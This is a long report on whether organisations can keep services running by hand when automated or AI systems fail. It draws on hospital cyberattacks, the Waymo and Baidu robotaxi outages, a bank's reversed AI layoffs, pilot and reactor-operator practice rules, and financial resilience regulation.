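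Researchers at the University of California San Diego later measured which hospitals' internet-connected services had stopped responding. They detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data, or 34 percent, according to Digital Health Insights. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that of the 1,098 services affected, 239 served patients or the staff treating them, 169 supported hospital operations and 58 were for research. This Week Health's *More Than 750 Hospitals Experienced Disruptions At Hands Of Crowdstrike Breach* gives a median downtime of about five hours, though some outages lasted more than 48 hours.

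These figures don't show that the other 1,473 hospitals were better prepared. Many of them may not have used CrowdStrike on the services the researchers could see, in which case their staff never had to take over anything. Measurements from outside a hospital also can't show what happened on its wards. A hospital could count as disrupted because a research database was down, even if its patients noticed nothing, while another could appear unaffected although the computers at its nurses' stations had failed.

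The figures are better evidence for using more than one security supplier. A hospital could keep using any computers that did not run CrowdStrike's software, because the update could not disable them, whether or not its staff knew how to work on paper. However, maintaining two kinds of security software adds costs.

The outage was also much shorter than Ireland's, and a hospital that loses its computers for five hours won't have months of paper records to type in afterwards. The total cost was still large because so many organisations' systems failed at the same time. Digital Health Insights cites estimates of $5 billion to $10 billion for Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, and close to $2 billion for health care.

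Researchers could usefully compare hospitals that lost the same systems for the same length of time, to see whether those that had recently practised paper procedures delayed fewer tests and cancelled fewer operations. Counting the services that stopped responding is a reasonable first step, because it identifies the hospitals to compare.

### What case reports cannot show

PwC, which reviewed the attack on Ireland's health service, believes the attack would certainly have been much worse without the efforts of staff. This is hard to doubt, because patients still needed treatment. But there is no identical attack without those efforts to compare it with, so PwC cannot calculate how much worse it would have been, or how much difference more practice would have made. For firms deciding how much to spend on training, the effect of more practice is the more useful figure.

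Comparisons between parts of an organisation hit by the same attack at the same time give better evidence. PwC found that the parts of the Irish health service that still relied on paper records were arguably the best equipped to keep going. At Hydro, four businesses stayed close to normal output while the fifth struggled. But the less affected parts also had less to lose, or did work that depended less on current information, so their success may be weak evidence of their staff's skill. PwC took the result as a sign of how much the service still needed to modernise, with better protection built in, and did not recommend going back to paper.

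These cases may also overstate how well manual fallback works, because retired workers returning to save a factory make a good story and a company that recovers well has more reason to publicise it. BTW Media makes a similar complaint about admiring accounts of Hydro, and argues that a manual fallback should be judged by measures such as how quickly it starts, how much work it can handle, its error rate and how long people can keep it up. Few of these figures are public for any of the four cases. Successful recoveries could also be underrepresented, since an attack that staff handled without much trouble may never become news, and governments usually commission long investigations only after a disaster.

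Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, halted production for about five weeks in September and October 2025 after a cyberattack. A modern car factory needs thousands of parts to arrive in the right order, and presumably nobody could organise that by hand at anything like the usual speed, even though the workers still knew how to build cars. For such a company, tested data backups and a quick way to rebuild its systems may be worth much more than practice at manual work.

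Comparing many organisations may give better evidence than describing one. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) reports that Hannah Neprash is leading a project on rural and safety-net hospitals, which will also look for ways to protect patients during an attack. The project would be most informative if researchers recorded how well prepared each hospital was before it was attacked, because afterwards they may be tempted to describe any hospital that coped as well prepared.

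## AI-run services that needed people at short notice

A robotaxi company depends on AI more than the hospitals and factories hit by attacks depended on their computers. The software drives the car, and nobody inside is expected to take over. The company still employs people for situations the software can't resolve, but they work remotely and each serves many cars.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

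On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Sometimes the car also requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the junction until the agent answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

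The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, responses slowed, and some cars waited at junctions for replies. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car was classed as unable to continue without outside help. This count overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic. In more than 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). Its summary refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

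### Why a team sized for ordinary days falls behind

Waymo (2026) said in a February post on remote assistance that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A hypothetical company with a similar ratio might have 20 agents for 800 cars in one city. If each car sends one request an hour on an ordinary day, and an agent takes a minute to deal with it, about 13 agents are busy on average and cars hardly ever have to wait.

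If a power cut makes each car send a request after every ten minutes of driving, the 800 cars at first send about 80 requests a minute, and the agents can answer only 20. The queue grows until only 200 cars are still driving, which together send 20 requests a minute. By then, 20 cars are being helped and 580 are waiting, each for about 29 minutes to get a one-minute answer. Roughly 500 cars have stopped within about 20 minutes of the start of the power cut.

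To answer every request immediately, the company would need at least 73 agents, and most of the 53 extra agents would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It could borrow agents from other cities instead. If it had Waymo's 70 agents and 3,000 cars, the 2,200 cars elsewhere would keep about 37 agents busy, leaving 33 for the city without power, less than half the number needed. If a fault affected the whole fleet, the company would have no agents to borrow.

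The company could also reduce the number of requests. If each car sent only one for every 40 minutes of driving, the original 20 agents could just about keep up. The cars would then have to cross most of the dark junctions without confirmation, so the company would need good evidence that they could do this safely.

The request rates in this example are invented, and the real queue was much less severe, with about two long stops per car over 11 hours. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith suggests that the way a company manages its queue can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Smith also points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car that another one is still blocking.

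### What the queue did to emergency services

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how some of these stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews. The first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met another disabled car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. A third car blocked a fire crew heading to a different fire.

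Waymo has a hotline for these situations, but it had a queue too. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo's shortage of staff therefore took up dispatchers' time on a day when they were handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than average.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets immediately. The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Cars presumably still had to cross dark junctions to get back to their depots.

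Suspending service earlier might have helped considerably. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Waymo's own timeline partly supports this. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and by about 3 p.m. the company was calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. It had several hours of warning before the requests piled up, although it says the cars were handling dark signals well during that time.

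Most of what is known about the queue comes from Waymo, which has an interest in how the event looks. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in early January the company's representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo gave no total for the stops until three weeks later. It knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars. The city found at least four, and believes its count is too low because staff put their work ahead of paperwork. Waymo still treats the length and location of individual stops as confidential, so only Waymo and the regulator can check how long the typical car blocked the road.

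### Numbers, skill and authority

The main problem seems to have been a shortage of people rather than skill. Remote agents must hold a driving licence, and Waymo checks their driving history. Nearly all the stalled cars eventually drove on, which suggests that agents could usually resolve the situation once they got to it. The staff who answer the emergency hotline may have lacked some skill, since Waymo told city supervisors in March that it had increased their training.

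Agents also advise the cars rather than drive them, and a car can reject the advice. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some staff in the United States can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles per hour to leave a traffic lane, but that they had never done so outside training. The restriction is sensible because a remote driver with a delayed or broken video connection could cause a crash. But it means that somebody may have to go to the car in person when it rejects the advice. Smith raised the possibility that this happened in San Francisco, though Waymo's account mentions only the backlog.

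People standing next to the car may have no authority over it either. According to the fire department, firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to Waymo through the car's outside speaker. If Waymo can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can. Each step takes time, and two of them need someone at Waymo to answer.

San Francisco could not order Waymo to stop. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing on the blackout, said the city "cannot regulate Waymo" because the state has that power. During the power cut, the mayor contacted Waymo directly. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, says he texted the company's co-chief executive to demand a suspension and the company complied. Waymo describes the contact as part of its collaboration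 with the city. In both accounts, the city relied on a personal connection, which would be a poor substitute for a formal procedure.

Waymo's confirmation check puts a human in the loop, meaning the car cannot proceed until a person approves. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) recommend this arrangement for high-consequence decisions in critical infrastructure. It is a sensible precaution for a single car at a confusing junction, but when hundreds of cars need approval at once, people cannot respond fast enough and the waiting cars block the road. Sharma and Pursiainen also suggest that systems may need to switch between forms of oversight as conditions change, which would have suited this case better than one rule for every dark traffic signal.

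### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo mostly responded by reducing the need for people. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, and with that context the cars send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals also triggers an internal alert, so managers can act sooner. The company told the supervisors that it had begun sorting operational problems by priority, but would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

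California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026, and the parts on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can also close an emergency zone electronically, and CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that robotaxis must then leave it within two minutes. The cars must also have a manual override.

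The 30-second rule would have made a large difference to the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on one call, but an agent who picks up immediately may still have no crew nearby to move the car. San Francisco had asked for more, including emergency plans scaled to each company's fleet size and joint exercises to test them. Unlike phone response times, an exercise would show how many cars a company can clear in an hour.

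Waymo cars later got stuck again for other reasons. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some sat in gridlock over the July 2026 holiday until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours. More remote agents could not have recharged them. On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars stopped on flooded streets (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A software update that recognises power cuts does not help in a flood. Updates can fix causes a company has already seen, but it still needs enough people to respond to new ones.

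### Safer on ordinary days

Waymo's cars may still be safer than human drivers. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites research in which they crash less often than human benchmarks, and the company says they also have fewer crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. Waymo has supplied much of this evidence, but if its cars do crash less often, putting a driver back in every car to prepare for a rare power cut could cause more injuries than it prevented.

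But crash rates leave out other kinds of harm. If a robotaxi blocks a street and an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late, the delay does not count as a crash, even if the patient gets worse. Human drivers probably make more mistakes at dark junctions than Waymo's software does, but each decides separately when to go, whereas Waymo's cars can all be waiting for an answer from the same small group of people.

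A better comparison would include delays and blocked roads per mile as well as crashes per mile. Waymo has published enough data to start this comparison for one day in one city, but not enough to estimate how often a delay causes serious harm.

### Robotaxis stranded in Wuhan

The largest similar stoppage of 2026 was in the Chinese city of Wuhan, where the internet company Baidu runs hundreds of robotaxis. More than 100 of them stopped on the roads on the evening of 31 March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out.

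During a Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan, one passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger eventually left the car. Others waited for nearly two hours, according to local reports cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries.

The police blamed a system failure, and Baidu had not published a detailed cause by early September. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says the cars lost contact with the company's cloud computers and stopped as a precaution. If that is correct, Wuhan needed a different kind of backup from San Francisco, where Waymo's remote agents could still help a car once they got to its request. Remote agents cannot help a car they cannot contact, so Baidu needed crews who could drive to the stopped cars, and it evidently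 had too few within reach.

A draft Chinese safety standard, completed in June, addresses this weakness by requiring cars to cope on their own when they lose remote help. Companies would then need fewer crews, but cars that can drive safely without a connection are presumably harder to build than cars that stop.

Baidu suspended the whole service in Wuhan the next day. Cars began to reappear in August, mainly in the suburbs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). People in Wuhan could still travel in other ways, but a city that relied on robotaxis for most of its journeys would have found a four-month suspension much harder to cope with than an evening of blocked roads.

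### A bank that cut too many people

Commonwealth Bank of Australia found that it was short of people before the staff it planned to cut had left. In July 2025, it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 that it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. It reversed the decision on the 45 roles the following month.

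The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff reported that their workload was rising, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The union took the dispute to a workplace tribunal. The bank then apologised to the employees and admitted, in a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

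Both claims about the calls could be true. A bot can take 2,000 simple calls a week while the total number of calls grows, or while the calls that people still answer get longer. Even without such growth, the saving looks small compared with the 45 jobs cut. If an employee answers 50 calls a day, or 250 a week, 2,000 fewer calls would free eight people. They would free 45 only if each person answered about nine calls a day. The bank may have counted other work or expected the bot to take over more calls later, but it did not explain this in its statement.

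The bank let the 45 employees choose whether to keep their roles, move to other jobs in the bank or leave. It did not say how many chose each option. The union called the reversal a major win, and it had reason to present the bot as unfavourably as possible. The bank admitted a mistake about staffing but not a fault in the bot.

This case is good evidence that a company can misjudge how many people it still needs after introducing AI. There is very little evidence here about lost skill, because the employees had been doing the work throughout and those who stayed could carry on. If the bank had noticed its mistake six months after staff left, it would have had to recruit and train replacements while customers waited. It could have avoided most of this risk by running the bot alongside the full staff through a busy period and measuring how much work was left for people before deciding whose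 jobs to cut.

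## Rules, audits and surveys on keeping a fallback

California's 30-second limit for robotaxi companies to answer first responders is easy to enforce because anyone can time a phone call. A rule that people must be able to take over from an automated system is much harder to enforce because their skills can fade while results stay excellent. Nuclear regulators require operators to have worked recently and test them every year, while aviation regulators require a minimum number of takeoffs and landings. The main rules that apply to AI systems set no comparable minimum.

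### Reactor operators

In the United States, *Subpart F—Licenses* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires reactor operators, as a condition of their licence, to work "a minimum of seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter". That is 224 to 240 hours a year, or about an eighth of a working year of 1,800 hours.

An operator who falls short, even by one shift, must work 40 hours of shifts under supervision before resuming the job. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the required handovers between shifts. This gives the operator time to learn the current state of the plant, which Bainbridge thought necessary. Each licence covers only one facility, so a company can't fill a gap with an operator licensed only at another plant.

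Operators also have to pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification programme, which can last no more than two years. Their shifts alone would not show that they can cope with a failure, because they may spend a quiet shift mostly watching instruments. The standard programme lists 27 manoeuvres and failures for operators to practise, where they apply to the plant's design. Operators work through 12 every year, including a shutdown, a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. They work through the other 15 every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the chain reaction. They can use a simulator to practise any that they don't carry out at the plant.

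A plant can replace this list with its own training programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves, but the annual test still applies. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, operating tests cover control of the reactor in normal, abnormal and emergency situations and how well a person works as part of the control room team.

The company that runs the plant normally gives these tests to its own staff, but the NRC can give them instead. NRC inspectors also check whether operators meet their licence conditions, whether the company can judge their performance properly and whether the simulator is good enough, according to the agency's *Inspection Manual*. Few other employers have to show an outsider that their staff tests are adequate.

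Operators at non-power reactors, which mostly serve research and training, need only four hours of practice a quarter, about a fifteenth of the requirement at a power plant. This is presumably because non-power reactors are simpler and can do less harm. After a lapse, operators must complete six supervised hours before resuming.

The minimum staffing rules for existing nuclear plants may not apply to new ones. A separate set of licensing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *10 CFR Part 53*, has its own sections on staffing, the role of personnel in safe operation, and operators' proficiency. There is a reasonable argument for requiring less of the staff if a reactor can shut down and cool itself without them. Such a plant would, in effect, have safe shutdown as its backup and depend less on people.

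### Takeoffs, landings and the autopilot

Airline pilots face a much lighter minimum requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, but pilots can do them in a simulator and don't have to switch off the automation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally bars the autopilot below 500 feet after takeoff, so pilots fly the first part of the climb by hand. Beyond that, a pilot could probably meet the rule with very little manual flying.

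Part 135, which covers commuter and charter operators, has stricter wording. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualifications* requires the captain of a passenger flight to have made the takeoffs and landings "as the sole manipulator of the flight controls", so those flown by a colleague don't count. The rule still covers only the beginning and end of a flight, and the pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment had the most trouble with tasks in between, such as working out where they were.

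An airline pilot who misses the 90-day count faces a harder task than one who meets it. They must make three takeoffs and landings observed by a check pilot, who examines other pilots, and these must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument approach to the lowest permitted minimum. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying them. Pilots who stay current are also tested, because other rules require regular training and checks for every airline pilot.

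The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013) told airlines that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover the aircraft quickly, and it encouraged but did not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low.

### What the auditors found

Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA had not checked whether airlines had followed this advice. Its auditors visited nine airlines, picked at random from 81, and found that only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but said nobody had done an industry-wide analysis to confirm this.

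Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of them told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. The airline's senior managers told the auditors that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the policy allowed almost no practice, even though its wording was much like the FAA's advice.

A sample of nine is too small to show how common such policies were. If two of the nine discouraged manual flying, the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 60 percent. The finding about the FAA is much stronger because it doesn't depend on the sample. The agency had no way to find out how often pilots flew by hand, and had given its inspectors no guidance on judging whether pilots got enough practice.

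None of the initial simulator programmes that the auditors reviewed specified how much time pilots should spend flying manually. A test that lets pilots use the autopilot also does not measure how well they fly without it. One pilot who conducts evaluations on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

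The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough opportunity to maintain their manual skills, and metrics for how well they monitor the automation. The FAA accepted the first recommendation but argued that its 2013 training rule already dealt with it. It rejected metrics as the basis for training and offered to define pilots' monitoring duties instead. The auditors considered both points unresolved. They had cited a report whose contributors believed that pilots concentrate on the skills they will be evaluated on, which is a good argument for metrics.

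The 2013 training rule, which the FAA described as emphasising manual handling skills, was a substantial change. Airlines had until 2019 to comply, according to the Inspector General. Pilots must now practise flying an arrival and a departure by hand, and an examiner must assess them on it. They also train for the loss of reliable airspeed readings, which misled almost every pilot in Casner and colleagues' experiment. The rule provides a test of unaided performance, but it doesn't measure how much pilots fly by hand at work.

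### Advice that is still voluntary

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that every airline identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. It also recommends treating each pilot as responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually. Like the 2013 advice, it is not legally binding.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also gave only advice when it updated its own bulletin in June 2025. It found that airlines still differed widely. Some required full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) recommends that airlines include manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights, but the agency concluded that the concern did not justify a binding directive.

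EASA is also more cautious than the FAA about practising manual flying with passengers on board, and wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may do it. This seems reasonable, because automation has made routine flying more precise and reduced the workload, and flying by hand gives up some of that benefit. EASA suggests that airlines use recorded flight data to see how far pilots stray from the normal path when they fly manually, and adjust their policies accordingly. An airline that did this would also find out how much manual flying its pilots do, which seven of the nine American airlines had not analysed.

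The airline rules have weaker requirements for practice than the reactor rules, but fairly strong requirements for testing. That may be sensible if simulators can teach most of what pilots need. But recent practice predicted performance in the field studies of pilots, so an airline that relied on occasional simulator sessions would be taking a risk that nobody has measured well.

### Whether a system is trustworthy and whether a service survives

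Shelby, of the University of Oxford, separates rules about whether an AI system deserves trust from rules about whether a service can continue when the system fails. A bank's credit-scoring model can satisfy the first set of rules by being accurate, fair, well documented and properly supervised. The bank would still be exposed under the second set if it could not lend after the supplier withdrew the model.

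The European Union's AI Act mainly addresses trust in AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and are aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could do the work when the system is unavailable. Someone who can recognise a bad decision and stop the system might therefore satisfy the Act but be unable to take over the work.

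Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, comes closer to requiring a backup. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way developers can make a high-risk system robust. But these are technical measures, and a developer could provide them even if none of the customer's staff knew how to do the job.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, although Shelby described it as a provisional agreement.

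Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to manage the risks of their information technology, test whether they can withstand disruption, report incidents and control their dependence on suppliers. Shelby argues that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information technology under DORA, and that firms therefore cannot wait for the AI Act before preparing for losing the system.

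British regulators require something similar. A financial firm must identify its important business services and set the most disruption it could accept to each, called an *impact tolerance*. It must then show that it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The transitional period for these rules ended in 2025. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies them to AI and has declined to write special rules because, it says, the technology changes within months.

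### How a tolerance limits the number of people needed

An impact tolerance can make a fallback much cheaper, because a firm does not have to replace everything the AI system does. Suppose an insurer's AI system handles 1,500 claims a day, 300 of them from people who need emergency housing. The insurer decides that no emergency claim may wait more than a day. If a clerk can process 15 claims a day without AI, the insurer needs 20 clerks for the emergency claims, instead of 100 for all claims.

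The smaller number works only for a while, because the other 1,200 claims a day go into a backlog. After ten working days the backlog reaches 12,000, and some of those claims will have become urgent by then. The insurer therefore has to test the plan over the full length of the interruption it expects to survive, because a two-hour exercise would reveal neither the backlog nor the urgent claims in it.

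A time limit also doesn't catch a silent failure, in which the system keeps responding but gives wrong answers. Shelby recommends that firms also set a minimum accuracy and regularly test the system on cases whose right answers they know. If accuracy fell below the minimum, the firm would treat the system as failed and start its fallback. This is sensible, but harder for a firm that rents its model because, as Shelby acknowledges, the supplier may change the model without notice and customers can't see inside it.

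Regulators could still accept a plan that exists only on paper. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the manual process has too few staff, if they can't work without the AI, or if they don't practise it often enough to keep it usable. Shelby also proposes that the senior manager accountable for a service be able to describe its fallback. These are one researcher's recommendations for meeting the British and European rules, so a firm can't assume that its regulator will check for them.

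Shelby claims that many firms have a gap here because one department handles AI risk, another handles resilience, and the two rarely share a register. That sounds plausible for a large bank, but Shelby gives no count of firms to support it.

### Suppliers that many firms share

Each firm can examine its own dependence on a supplier, but it can't see how many others would lose the same service at once. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators published their rules for these suppliers in November 2024. According to Shelby, commentators expect major AI and cloud companies to be among those designated. DORA has a comparable oversight system for critical technology suppliers.

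Supervising the supplier may make correlated failures less common, but it doesn't give customers people who can do the work when the AI fails. A customer also needs to assess all its uses of the supplier together. In one of Shelby's examples, a single model supports a firm's customer assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. These uses may not be critical individually, but they would all fail together.

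Plans can also rely on the same people. If each of those three departments names the same 20 experienced employees as its backup, every plan will look adequate and pass when tested on its own. But if the supplier has an outage, the firm will need 60 people and have only 20.

### Whether AI users should have a practice floor

The table compares what the rules demand of a fallback.

| Rule | Recent practice required | Test required |
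|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators (10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59) | 56 to 60 hours a quarter | Operating test every year |
| US airline pilots (14 CFR 121.439) | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Supervised flying after a lapse, besides the regular checks under other rules |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None specified | None specified for work without the AI |
| UK operational resilience rules | None specified | Proof that the service stays within its impact tolerance |

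A regulator could copy the reactor rules and require, for example, that anyone named as a backup for an AI system do the job without it for 56 hours a quarter. The hours would be simple to check, but the regulator would struggle to say what people should practise. A reactor operator does a clearly defined job at one plant, and engineers can list most of the failures the operator should practise handling. The work that firms give to AI agents varies much more and may change several times a year.

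Hours of practice are also an imperfect guide to skill, as the Polish colonoscopy study may show. Counting people can mislead too. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where reviewers assess papers and area chairs weigh the reviews and help make decisions. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by about 60 percent and the number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs grew by only 32 percent, so the average load per chair rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1. An auditor who counted only reviewers would have missed this increase.

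The British approach avoids some of these problems because it applies to the service itself. A firm can meet its tolerance with people, a second supplier or older software, whichever is the cheapest option that works. But the firm sets its own tolerance and runs its own tests, and it has an obvious interest in finding that it passes. With a minimum practice requirement, an inspector can at least count how much practice takes place.

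The annual test, rather than the number of hours, is probably the best part of the reactor rules to copy. A regulator could require firms with critical AI systems to do the work without them once a year, at a realistic volume, and report how much they completed and how many errors they made. It could also set a minimum result, like the floor on detected errors that Gan and Gan model. Firms could then decide how much practice their people need to pass. The NRC's inspections suggest also having someone outside the firm check that the test was hard enough.

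Even a good test can become too predictable. The Inspector General cites a 2013 NASA study in which pilots dealt with abnormal events both in the scripted form common in airline training and in less predictable conditions. The study concluded that the responses pilots practise in training may not carry over well to real flights. Similarly, a firm that switches off its AI on the same quiet Sunday every year, with its best people on duty, may learn little about how it would cope with an outage at a busy time.

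### What surveys can establish

Surveys have measured the use of AI better than readiness to work without it. The Bank of England and the FCA published their third survey of AI in British financial services in November 2024. Shelby reports that about three quarters of firms were using AI and another tenth planned to start within three years. Foundation models, the general-purpose kind that includes language models, accounted for about a sixth of uses. Most uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small fraction were fully autonomous.

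These figures are almost two years old and probably understate current use. The firms were answering their own regulators, so they had reason to describe their controls favourably but less reason to misreport whether they use AI. The results show that the resilience rules matter to most of the industry. They can't show how many firms could keep a service running by hand, because a firm that uses AI for marketing and one that uses it to approve every loan both count as users.

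A study of airline pilots suggests that asking firms whether they have a fallback would not be enough. The Inspector General describes the 2010 study, done for the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, which tested 30 experienced American pilots. Eighty percent of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But when they had only basic instruments, the pilots' average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standard.

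Managers probably know even less about their staff's unaided skill than those pilots knew about their own. A survey would therefore be more informative if it asked when staff last did the job with the AI off, how long the exercise lasted, and what share of the normal work they finished. Respondents could still exaggerate, but those at a firm that had never run such an exercise would be less likely to give a reassuring answer by mistake.

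## What a human fallback costs and when it pays

A firm that switched off its AI for a day would find out how much work its staff can do alone, but it would lose some output. Lost output is often the largest cost of a human fallback, but it is easy to overlook because the firm is never billed for it. The firm may also pay wages to reserve staff it doesn't need on ordinary days, hire trainers and simulators, keep paper or offline records up to date, and take people away from work for drills. Customers and patients are also worse off if they get slower or less accurate service while staff practise.

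### What real backups have cost

The FAA rule *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) made US airline pilots practise manual arrivals and departures. It assumes that these exercises add 30 to 45 minutes to each recurrent training session and that a simulator costs $500 an hour, which comes to $250 to $375 per session, plus the instructor.

The FAA estimated that the rule would cost $323.1 million over ten years if simulators cost $550 an hour, and $332.4 million if they cost $600. The difference implies about 186,000 hours of simulator time. At $500 an hour, the total would be about $314 million, including $93 million for simulator rental. Most of the rest presumably pays for people's time. The total includes some training that has little to do with automation, such as recovering from a bounced landing. It excludes travel because the FAA assumed airlines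 could fit the exercises into existing training days.

Hospital drills can be much cheaper. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a drill in which 60 staff at a South Korean hospital used a virtual copy of the hospital, with 317 clinical spaces, to practise handling simulated outpatients without the main computer system. The drill took about 80 hours of staff time, or 0.038 of a full-time job, compared with about 150 hours for a conventional drill the year before. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, the two drills would cost $4,000 and $7,500. These figures count only participants' time, not the cost of building the virtual hospital.

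The drill took only 80 hours partly because it was small. Staff treated seven simulated patients, while the hospital has about 3,500 outpatient visits a day, so the drill tested whether the procedure worked but not how many patients the hospital could treat that way. The scenario also assumed that the network and internal messaging still worked, which Irish hospitals could not rely on in 2021. Even so, 80 hours is very little for a large hospital, so the time required is probably not the only reason that preparation and staff training are "often neglected", according to research quoted in *Operational disruption in healthcare associated with software functionality issue*.

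Offline records need equipment as well as practice. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes a London intensive care unit that kept an offline copy of patients' charts. Staff could open it from any networked computer if the main server failed, or print it from designated backup computers if the whole network failed. The plan let the unit switch to paper during an eight-hour failure. The computers and printers probably cost little compared with the work of keeping the copy current.

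Practice on live equipment can be expensive even when the staff are already on the payroll. An NRC analysis describes reactors that had to interrupt their return to full power after a long shutdown so that operators could take turns changing the power level. Plant managers said a simulator could save money and let operators practise a wider range of situations.

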